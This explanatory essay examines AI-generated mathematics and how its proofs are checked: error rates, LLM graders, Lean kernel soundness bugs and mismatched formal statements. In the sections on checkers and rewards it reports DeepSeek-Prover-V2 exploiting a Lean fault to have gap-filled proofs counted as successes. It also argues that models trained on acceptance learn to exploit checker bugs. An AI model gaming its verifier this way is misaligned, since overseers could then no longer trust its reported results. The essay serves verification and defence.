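In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured this effect, known as *belief bias*. Their participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%.

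Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and language models the same reasoning problems. Both reasoned more accurately when the logical answer agreed with everyday knowledge. People's response times were also related to how confident the models were. But on a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, people did much worse than the large models and made different mistakes.

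The experiment shows that a system trained on human text can pick up a human bias that nobody intended to teach it. We can't use it to compare mathematicians with today's models, because the participants were not professional mathematicians and the models are several generations old.

### One sign error and three retractions

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 AI-generated papers on 7 October 2026, the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

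Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this isn't the model's error rate, because it counts only the mistakes that someone had found. Few of the papers can have been read carefully in one day, and one of them, on the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long. If specialists had checked only 40 papers closely by then, three withdrawals would suggest a rate of 7.5%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 14 more papers had needed repairs by 10 October, and describes this as normal for frontier research. Including them gives 17 out of 722, or 2.4%, but this figure still depends on how many papers people had read.

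The papers are also a selected sample. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them, so the count leaves out any errors in the other attempts. Some of the papers also share errors or depend on one another. The three withdrawals came from a single slip, and other papers have similar links. For example, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which proves that no algorithm can tell which equations have a solution in fractions, relies on two new results from the same release. An error in either result could undermine it.

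There is no good error rate for human papers to compare with these figures. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that mathematicians are used to finding mistakes in published papers but rarely correct them in public, though specialists in the field know about them.

### Which mistakes are shared

Models and mathematicians both leave out steps that turn out to matter. In the 2025 olympiad test, o3-mini often labelled essential steps "trivial". Mathematicians do something similar when they write "a routine calculation", as in one of the papers that LeanMarathon formalised. Sign errors are just as familiar, since a wrong sign looks almost the same as the right one.

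Another shared mistake is trusting a pattern too soon. Petrov and colleagues found that models often checked a few small cases and then asserted the general claim without proof. Pierre de Fermat did much the same in the seventeenth century when he came to believe that 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is always prime. It is prime for n from 0 to 4, where it equals 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. But for n = 5 it is 4,294,967,297, which is not prime because it equals 641 × 6,700,417.

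Mathematicians and models also both agree too readily, though the pressure to agree may have different sources. Voevodsky's readers trusted a respected author, while the models in BrokenMath agreed with whoever was asking.

Some mistakes are much more characteristic of models. One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's most frequent mistakes in the 2025 test was citing sources that don't exist. A mathematician may misremember a theorem or cite the wrong paper, but inventing a reference would normally be fraud. Models do it without any apparent intent to deceive, perhaps because a plausible citation is what usually comes next in that kind of text.

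Training can also give models odd habits. Developers often train models on problems with a single final answer, which the model has to put in a box so that a program can find it. On a problem whose answer was "all even numbers", the model QwQ worked out that every even number qualifies and then put only 2 in the box. A human contestant who had found the right answer probably wouldn't make this mistake.

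The models' abilities are also uneven in ways that would be unusual in a human mathematician. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 37 percentage points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on research questions but 18 points lower on spotting false claims. We would expect a mathematician who is much better at answering research questions to be better at spotting false claims as well. GPT-6.1 Sol led on both tests but was well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at writing Lean proofs, possibly because Opus is better at coding.

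In 2025, models differed most from human mathematicians in confidence, because they presented wrong proofs as confidently as right ones. This has largely changed for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra got 13 answers wrong on the August set of research questions, and it presented all 13 as guesses. Readers still can't assume that other models will present their wrong answers this way.

### Should we call it intuition?

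Some models have intuition in the narrow sense that they make judgements without a derivation. The small network that predicted implications in the Equational Theories Project is one example. Human intuition isn't guaranteed to be right either, and the experiments on belief bias suggest that people and models can go wrong for similar reasons.

Thurston described people as good at sensing where a proof might be weak, and models may do something similar. Castillo-Ramirez had wondered for some time whether a subtle calculation in his own 2023 paper was right. He asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check the paper, and it found a mistake in the same section. The proof of one theorem misdescribed which inputs certain functions send to the same output. But the model may have found the mistake by working through the calculation, which would be derivation rather than intuition.

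It is harder to say that Qwen3-4B has hunches. If a person has a hunch that a statement is false, we expect the hunch to survive a request to prove the statement. Qwen3-4B could disprove most of the false statements, but it also "proved" more than half of them when asked to, so it is difficult to say which statements it judged to be true. Context affects human judgement too, as the experiment with supposed authors showed, but the mathematicians in that experiment had some reason to read a student's argument differently from a colleague's.

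People usually also count a sense of how sure to be as part of intuition. The objection that models lack this sense was strong in 2025, when they presented nearly every proof as a success. It is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra can complete a whole test of false claims without bluffing.

The word is a reasonable label for what the proposer contributes to a search, but it is misleading when it makes people expect human errors. A referee used to human authors will concentrate on the difficult steps and assume that the references exist, and so can miss references that a model has invented.

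### Language models as judges

AI systems write far more proofs than people can read, so developers also use language models to grade them. The simplest grader is a general model given instructions, a correct solution and a marking scheme. Other graders receive further training. For example, BrokenMath graded solutions to the original problems with OPC-R1-8B, a model trained on similar problems and solutions.

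Human grades are expensive, so Ospanov and colleagues generate training material by planting errors in correct proofs. Their system, TROJAN, gives a model a correct proof, a marking scheme and a target score. If the target is 4 out of 7, the model has to add errors that should lower the score by three points. It then checks and revises the proof until the errors fit the target, which serves as the proof's grade. When experts graded 50 of these proofs, 83% of their grades were within a point of the target. Training on the material brought a judge's grades closer to the experts'. But a model may find it easier to recognise errors it plants on purpose than errors it makes unknowingly.

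The 2025 olympiad test shows how lenient an untrained judge can be. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the correct solutions and marking schemes and asked them to grade the attempted solutions. The table gives average scores out of 42 for six of the 11 models.

| Solutions written by | Human graders | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
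| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

Human graders gave the 11 models' solutions an average of 4.6 points. o3-mini gave them an average of 18.7 and Claude 3.7 gave 17.5, both about four times the human average. o3-mini gave its own solutions 22 times as many points as the human graders did. These are scores, not yes-or-no verdicts, so we can't tell from them exactly how often either model would have accepted a wrong proof.

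Newer judges do better, but none of the 20 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested agreed with the two human experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. The experts' agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count far more than small ones.

Grading is hard partly because the model has to choose a grade from scratch. In Ospanov and colleagues' own method, MABGrader, a model first writes the best case it can for each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair each case is, from 1 to 5, and keeps returning to the most promising grades, using a formula much like AlphaProof's to choose which to consider next. The method improved agreement with experts by 26% over the best earlier grader.

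MathArena avoids much of the problem by giving its judge an easier task. Every statement in BrokenArXiv is false, so any claimed proof must be wrong, and the judge only has to check whether the response claims one. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 95 of 100 responses, and the human was mistaken in three of the five disagreements. This method works only when someone already knows that the statement is false, so it can't help with a new theorem.

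Even a fairly strict judge is a poor replacement for a kernel when there are many attempts. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong proofs. If a proposer writes 32 wrong proofs and the verdicts are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is about 81%. More judges can reduce the risk, but only if their errors differ. Three independent judges would all accept the same wrong proof only once in 8,000 times, but if all three miss the same kinds of mistake, the rate could stay close to 5%.

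Some evidence suggests that a judge favours models like itself. In the 2025 test, o4-mini followed the human graders most closely but gave OpenAI's solutions 41.3% more points. On average it overmarked the four OpenAI models by 8.5 points and the other seven by 2.8. Claude 3.7, from Anthropic, also favoured OpenAI's solutions, by 8.1%, so the bias can't always come from a shared developer. A judge could also favour a solution just because its style is familiar, so the bias doesn't show that the judge missed the same mistake as the model that wrote the solution.

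A model can also catch the kinds of errors it makes itself. Qwen3-4B could disprove statements that it would otherwise claim to prove, so asking a model to refute a claim may expose a problem that asking for a proof would hide. This helps only when the claim is false, because a true theorem has no counterexample. If a proof of a true theorem is wrong, someone still has to find the bad step.

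## How far can the checker's verdict itself be trusted?

A kernel only checks whether an expression has the right type, so a familiar style can't mislead it the way it can mislead a language model that grades proofs. But a kernel is a program and can have bugs. In the summer of 2026, people found several in Lean's kernel with help from AI.

### What acceptance establishes

If a kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses, provided that the logic is consistent and the kernel's code is correct. In everyday work, Lean's editor shows acceptance with two blue check marks beside the theorem. These marks can be misleading, because they appear even when the proof cites another theorem whose own proof contains `sorry`. Lean's reference manual therefore describes a series of stricter checks:

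| Check | What it adds | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | catches unfinished steps in this theorem and honest bugs in tactics | the imported files, including any axioms they add |
| List of axioms | catches gaps and extra axioms anywhere in the argument | the honesty of whoever wrote the imported files |
| lean4checker, which replays the stored proofs | catches theorems that bypassed the kernel | that the stored files are well formed and the computer is not compromised |
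| comparator, which checks the proof in isolation | catches deliberately misleading proofs | the statement, the logic, the isolation, comparator itself, and that no bug affects every kernel used |

Listing the axioms is also called an *axiom audit*. If the list contains axioms beyond the three standard ones, the theorem is only as reliable as those additions. An addition can be reasonable, for example when a proof needs an earlier result that is too hard to formalise. But in a December 2025 discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute wrote that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

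Lean can run a long calculation as compiled code, which is much faster than evaluating it in the kernel, and add the result as an axiom. Since version 4.29, each such calculation gets its own axiom, so an audit shows which calculations a theorem relies on. The tools lean4checker and comparator can't confirm these results because they don't have access to Lean's compiler.

Comparator checks Lean proofs that may have been written to deceive the user. Tactics are programs, so building a stranger's proof means running the stranger's code. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment on his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files, as he explains on Xena. Comparator also builds the proof in a sandbox, then exports the proof term and checks it outside, where the untrusted code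 can't interfere. The user writes the theorem in a separate file and lists the permitted axioms, as Lean's page on the tool shows. Comparator rejects a proof that changes the statement or uses an axiom that isn't on the list.

### A flaw in the logic or a flaw in the program

If Lean's rules allowed a contradiction, a kernel could follow them correctly and still accept a false theorem. Any other kernel that followed the same rules would accept it too. The only fix would be to change the logic and recheck everything, and some of Mathlib's proofs might fail.

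Such a flaw is very unlikely. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent with the assumption that there are infinitely many *strongly inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations on sets. Set theorists have worked with this assumption for decades without finding a contradiction. They can't rule one out completely, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

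Two systems can both be consistent and still prove different theorems, so this result leaves open whether Lean's logic and set theory agree. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved that Lean's logic and the extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

With a soundness bug, the logic's rules are fine, but the kernel's code fails to enforce one of them. Until it is fixed, the bug can do as much damage as a flaw in the logic, because it can let the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. For example, if 0 = 1, then multiplying both sides by x gives 0 = x for every number x, so all numbers are equal. But the bug affects only one program, and programmers can repair it without changing the logic. Anyone can then recheck old proofs with the corrected version.

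### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure. Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add 1. Then repeat. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

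The disproof showed nothing about the conjecture. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, which could just as easily have "proved" the conjecture true. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported the bug. The kernel had skipped a check on part of a complicated kind of definition. Ordinary users wouldn't have run into the bug, because the software that translates what they type makes the check itself. To exploit it, a program had to send its definition straight to the kernel.

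Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and a fix was available about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that the timing might be due to models having become strong enough to find such bugs.

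Isolation gave no protection, because the kernel lacked the check wherever it ran. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the fix's release note in the Lean Language Reference, confirms that the bug could get past comparator. It also advises anyone who must deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

Another kernel, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its code for these definitions is a translation of the official code. A second kernel is much less useful if it has the same bugs as the first.

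### Hunting for bugs with language models

Only six days earlier, Lean's developers had released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, another release note in the Lean Language Reference, a program could exploit this bug only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to fake a proof. Comparator was not affected because it keeps such programs out of the kernel's process.

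After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura reports that they found other bugs and fixed them all, and that nanoda caught every one. People have also used a language model to find seven bugs in Rocq.

Bugs outside the kernel can matter too. In September the security company Trail of Bits described a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean needs to run. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's blue check marks beside a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem. Trail of Bits found the fault, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

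Mistakes like these can survive years of normal use. Most honest errors in a proof produce an error message long before they reach an obscure part of the kernel, and all of Mathlib can pass through a kernel without ever needing the missing check. The programmers' own tests are likely to miss the bug too, because someone who didn't think of a check when writing the kernel probably won't think to test for it. Bug hunters deliberately try unexpected inputs, and AI systems can now do this quickly.

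### When acceptance is also the reward

A proposer that makes enough attempts can find a bug in the checker by chance. Suppose a model fools the checker once in a million attempts, whatever the statement. If it finds a valid proof in 10% of attempts, only about one accepted proof in 100,000 will be invalid. If it finds a valid proof only once in a million attempts, half of the accepted proofs will be invalid. If the statement is false, every accepted proof will be invalid. With 25,600 attempts at each of 1,000 false statements, the model would get invalid proofs accepted for about 25 of them.

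False proofs that the checker accepts are therefore concentrated among the hardest problems and the most surprising results. An accepted proof of a textbook exercise is almost certainly correct, but acceptance is weaker evidence for a proof of a famous open problem that thousands of automated attempts had failed to solve.

Training on acceptance makes this worse, because the rate doesn't stay at one in a million. A valid proof helps a model with similar theorems, but a proof of a contradiction works on every theorem, so a model rewarded for finding one can repeat it to earn rewards on every problem. AlphaProof could learn safely from mistranslated problems only because the accepted proofs were valid proofs of *some* statement, which would no longer be true if the checker had a soundness bug.

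Something similar has already happened with a simpler fault in Lean 4.9.0, where one tactic could leave a gap in a proof without the usual warning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B is an open model trained using Lean's verdicts, and its developers reported in 2025 that it was exploiting this fault. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, later ran the model on PutnamBench and audited the axioms of every proof that compiled. Some had passed a text search for `sorry` but still depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands for a missing proof.

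| Attempts per problem | False successes, sampling whole proofs | False successes, tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Tree search might encourage such proofs, because it uses the checker's verdict to decide where to look next. In Vamshi and Yang's system, each branch gets a score of up to 2, and up to 1 point of that is the share of its proof attempts that compile with no visible `sorry`. With 32 attempts per problem, each branch gets only two attempts, so one false success adds half a point and leads the system to search that branch more. But Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the difference between the two columns to the search method, and nobody has tested this explanation separately.

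The kernel correctly accepted proofs that followed from an axiom, and that axiom was on the list. The weak point was the scoring program, which searched for a word instead of checking the list. h1's final check with SafeVerify would have rejected these proofs, since it permits only the three standard axioms. Stricter checks during training needn't take much more compute, because most attempts fail at the first kernel and only the few that pass need an axiom audit and a second kernel.

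*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if agents have to get past a formal checker to earn their reward, and the checker isn't robust, they will learn to exploit it. The post backs this argument with a public wager. It also suggests that a model trained to defeat both Lean's kernel and a laboratory's monitoring could probably fool many people. The DeepSeek case supports the prediction about checkers. The claim about people is much more speculative, because a model could become good at finding missing checks in a program without becoming good at persuading people.

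### Are second checkers worth the cost?

Paulson objects to proof objects partly because they waste memory. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which he published two days after the Collatz fix, he adds that systems with proof objects seem to build too much into their kernels, which makes bugs more likely.

For example, we can define the even numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and that contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. Isabelle constructs this set from its basic axioms by taking the numbers that belong to *every* set meeting both conditions, and then proves that induction works for them. If the code for this construction has a bug, the proof fails and the user sees an error. Lean has a built-in rule for such definitions, so its kernel must check whether each one is legitimate. A mistake in this check can make a contradiction provable, and the bug behind the Collatz disproof was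 in this part of the kernel. Paulson notes that several soundness bugs in Rocq also came from features built into its kernel.

The construction in Isabelle takes far more work, but its developers only have to do it once. For anyone mainly concerned with soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which follow Milner's plan, or Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Makarius, one of Isabelle's developers, has written that no system in this family has been completely correct in recent decades.

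De Moura, Lean's creator, concluded instead that checking a proof with a second, independent program still works, as long as people keep both programs up to date. The false disproof needed two distinct bugs, one in each program. Such bugs don't have to be alike or in the same part of the code, but both must be unfixed at the same time, and a single proof has to exploit both.

Proof objects also allow a checker to run separately from the code that produced the proof. After the Collatz case, some people proposed stopping users' programs from sending definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could still tamper with Lean's stored files or the computer's memory. It is safer for the kernel to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

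Nanoda caught every bug from Selsam's search, which weakens Paulson's remark that he knew of no case where a second checker caught an error the first had missed. But people found these bugs by searching one kernel. An attacker who studied both would look for a pair of bugs, one in each kernel, as the Collatz disproof shows, and nobody has measured how hard such pairs are to find. Paulson's argument about the cause of the trouble fits the Collatz bug well. Lean's developers are acting on both his argument and the one for independent checkers. Arthur Adjedj, for example, is working on simpler kernels while others add independent ones.

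### Several kernels, one of them proved consistent

Lean 4.35, released in October 2026, makes rechecking much easier. A single command, `lake check`, exports a project's proofs and checks them in a sandbox with the official kernel, separated from the rest of Lean. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two newer kernels, con-leche and con-ron. It adds a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, whereas the normal version might give a wrong answer without warning.

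Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision from Breitner, according to de Moura. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, the collection has a *model* in set theory, which is an arrangement of sets in which all the accepted theorems are true. A statement and its opposite can't both be true in the same model, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction.

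This rules out a whole class of programming mistakes, including ones that nobody has thought of. A missing check like the one behind the Collatz disproof would make a step of the consistency proof impossible to complete. Carneiro is working on a similar proof for lean4lean, which had the same bug. By August the work had not reached the relevant definitions, and de Moura believes that covering them would have exposed the bug. He expects the proof to be complete within a few months.

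The guarantee still depends on several assumptions, including that the set theory used for the model is consistent and that the consistency proof is correct. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, which is partly circular, because a bug in the kernel could have let through a faulty proof about con-leche. However, an accidental bug would have to affect this particular proof, and other kernels can recheck it. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site for testing kernels, includes a test called con-leche. The results page *Checker "kiota"* shows that kiota, a kernel written from scratch in Rust, passed that test in under three minutes.

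The compiler and runtime also have to work correctly. The consistency proof covers neither the compiler, which turns con-leche's code into instructions for the computer, nor the library that handles very large whole numbers. If this library returned the wrong product for two large numbers, con-leche could accept a false equation even though its own code was correct. The fault that Trail of Bits found in September shows that runtime bugs are a realistic risk.

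Con-ron is meant to reduce this risk. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's method. Because the two kernels use different compilers and runtimes, they are very unlikely to share a low-level bug. Comparing their verdicts should therefore expose such a bug in either one.

Comparing con-ron with con-leche can't test their method, because con-ron copies it from con-leche. If the consistency proof had missed something, both would be wrong in the same way. Nanoda and kiota are more useful for catching such an error, even without consistency proofs, because their programmers wrote them separately.

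Proof size is becoming a practical limit on checking. One Lean project, a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, has more than 50 million lines, 20 times as many as Mathlib, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion. At con-leche's speed on Mathlib, a billion lines would take about 11 hours if time grows in proportion to length. Kiota took 37 minutes to check Mathlib and stopped without a verdict on a test called navier-stokes-euler. De Moura says the current way of using external kernels can't cope with such large projects. Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

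## How can a correct formal proof still mislead?

Even a kernel with no bugs confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement. If that statement differs from the theorem in the paper, Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. *Statement fidelity* means that the formal statement matches what the mathematician intended.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

In his November 2026 post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks right at first glance. In slightly different notation, it is:

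```lean
def FLT : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is greater than 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Fermat's Last Theorem requires x, y and z to be positive, and the code leaves out that condition.

Lean compiles this code without an error because defining a statement doesn't involve claiming that it is true. The mistake is fairly harmless, since any attempt to prove the statement would fail, and a prover that also looks for disproofs, as AlphaProof does, would soon try zeros.

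Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. The table shows how the theorem's meaning changes with the assumptions about x, y and z, with n greater than 2 throughout.

| Assumptions | What Lean could accept |
|---|---|
| none | only a disproof, using zeros |
| x, y and z are positive | Fermat's Last Theorem |
| x, y and z are positive, and n is a multiple of 4 | a special case that Fermat proved himself |
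| x, y and z are positive, and z is smaller than x | a triviality, because xⁿ is already more than zⁿ |
| x is positive, and x = 0 | a proof about no numbers at all |

Someone could name any of the last three "Fermat's Last Theorem", and Lean would accept the proof. The extra assumption is easy to spot here, but in a research paper it might be inside a definition several files away.

### Buzzard's four questions

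In 2025, people were already offering Lean code as evidence for surprising claims. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) noted that hobbyists and some cranks had begun using it to show that their proofs were right. Professional mathematicians, some of whom didn't know Lean well, were also using AI to translate their arguments into Lean.

Buzzard's post sets out four questions to ask about a Lean project, particularly an AI-generated one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four, which in paraphrase are:

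1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does it get past Lean's kernel by exploiting a bug?

Software can mostly answer the last three questions, but compiling can still be difficult in practice. When Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. An axiom audit and comparator help with the third question, and rechecking with several kernels helps with the fourth.

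No formal check tests whether a formal statement means the same as the original. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* separate translating a statement from translating a proof for this reason. A bad translation of a proof usually produces an error message, but a badly translated statement can say something different from the original without causing an error.

### Lean code in the OpenAI release

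Buzzard applied the first question to OpenAI's release of 722 papers. In about 38 of 290 cases with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI claimed only that the code went with the paper. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalisations were still incomplete.

His figures are slightly inconsistent. The post says around 45% of papers have Lean code, which would be about 325, but 290 is only 40% of 722. One figure counts papers and the other counts theorems, which may explain the difference. Either way, the code omits the main theorem in roughly one case in eight.

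One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, and Buzzard considers this corollary an impressive result but not the conjecture itself. The file is in a folder named for comparator challenges, so Comparator could correctly accept a proof of the corollary. That wouldn't show that the conjecture is true. A Mastodon commenter, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which links the study of shapes to algebra, has the same limitation.

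None of this suggests that the theorems are false. Buzzard has no reason to think the code would fail any of his tests, but as of November, nobody had run them systematically.

### Thousands of lines behind one statement

A statement is hard to check when it depends on many definitions. The Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, asks which features of certain geometric spaces come from polynomial equations. Someone has proposed a formal statement of it for Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems in Lean. Mathlib lacks several of the necessary definitions, so the statement alone, without a proof of the conjecture, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

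The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem lists them all, as several infinite families plus 26 exceptions called *sporadic groups*. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof. The theorem's statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, in a file that imports more than 250,000 lines of code. Only about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that affect the statement's meaning. At a minute per line, a person could read those definitions in 93 hours, while reading everything the file imports would take about two years of full-time work. But Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

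He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and have no valid proof. But this argument doesn't work for every error. If a definition were so loose that it also covered groups that aren't simple, the list would still be complete, and the theorem might be easier to prove.

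A wrong definition can also affect later work that builds on it. Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate every result that depends on it. Strictly speaking, those results would still follow from the definitions, but they might not be about what their names suggest.

This matters more as formal libraries grow. Hales reports that Jared Lichtman launched a project in September 2026 to put all known mathematics into formal code, and has asked people to imagine the next trillion lines. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the general idea but oppose doing it as fast as possible. They think a poorly run effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

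### The easy version of Erdős problem 124

A formal statement can also match a problem's wording but not its intended meaning. In late 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124 that turned out to be much easier than the question specialists cared about.

The problem is whether every large enough whole number can be written as a sum of powers of given bases, using each power of each base at most once. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 20 = 3² + 4 + 7. The problem covers any set of bases, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(base − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

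Aristotle's version allowed the zeroth power of each base, which is always 1. With 3, 4 and 7, the available numbers are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. If each number in such a list is at most 1 more than the sum of the numbers before it, every whole number is a sum of numbers from the list. The condition holds here because, for any number x in the list, the powers of 3 below x add up to at least (x − 1)/2, the powers of 4 to at least (x − 1)/3, and the powers of 7 to at least (x − 1)/6. Together they come to at least x − 1, as the condition requires. The same argument works for any permitted set of bases.

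Erdős and three co-authors posed the harder version in 1996. It allows only powers from some higher starting point and requires that the bases have no common factor. If the powers of 3, 4 and 7 start at the first power, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9. You can't make 5 or 6 from these, so the short argument fails. A proof has to show that such gaps eventually stop, wherever the powers start.

Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 was correct, and the version it proved was a reasonable reading of the problem, because Erdős's later wording was ambiguous. But anyone who heard only that an AI system had solved the problem could easily have thought it had proved the harder version.

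### Did Lean check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper?

Bastounis and colleagues raise a different problem in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. Even if the formal statement is right, a formal proof may not follow the written proof it is supposed to verify.

One example from school algebra is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A deliberately wrong proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

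A correct formal proof can mislead readers about whether the original argument was right. In a write-and-revise loop, any proof of the statement that Lean accepts seems to count as success, even if the model repaired an error or switched to another argument, since nothing in the loop compares the proof with the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

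Bastounis and colleagues argue that the same thing happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Their clearest example is a lemma about functions on a *torus*, which is like a square whose opposite edges are joined. The lemma solves an equation involving an unknown function's rate of change in one slanted direction. The paper's version requires m + 4 derivatives of the given function to control m derivatives of the solution, while the Lean version requires m + 5.

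The difference comes from an infinite sum. The given function can be split into waves of different frequencies, and the four extra derivatives limit the waves' contributions to about 1/r⁴ at frequency r. Solving the equation weakens this limit by a factor of r, to 1/r³, because some waves hardly change in the slanted direction. In two dimensions, the number of waves near frequency r is roughly proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof instead uses an auxiliary result that adds up terms of size 1/r⁴, and it needs a fifth derivative to make the terms that small.

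The paper's short argument for four derivatives appears sound, so this difference in method doesn't suggest an error. It also doesn't affect the main theorem, because the Lean lemma applies to functions with derivatives of every order. But a mathematician who needed the stronger bound for a less smooth function couldn't rely on Lean's check.

The Lean proof departs further from the paper on a bound involving the fluid's pressure. The paper cites a standard theorem to get its bound, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact and gets a bound with an extra quantity. The two bounds are hard to compare, but Lean's is stronger in one respect because it covers every moment in time, whereas the paper's covers almost every moment.

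Bastounis and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies, and in each of these two cases it reported one in just over three minutes. They told the model they were concerned about the translation, which could have encouraged it to agree. But they also explain both discrepancies in detail using the paper and the code, so these examples don't depend on the model's judgement. They give much less support for their prediction that OpenAI's proof about the related Euler equations contains substantial mistranslations.

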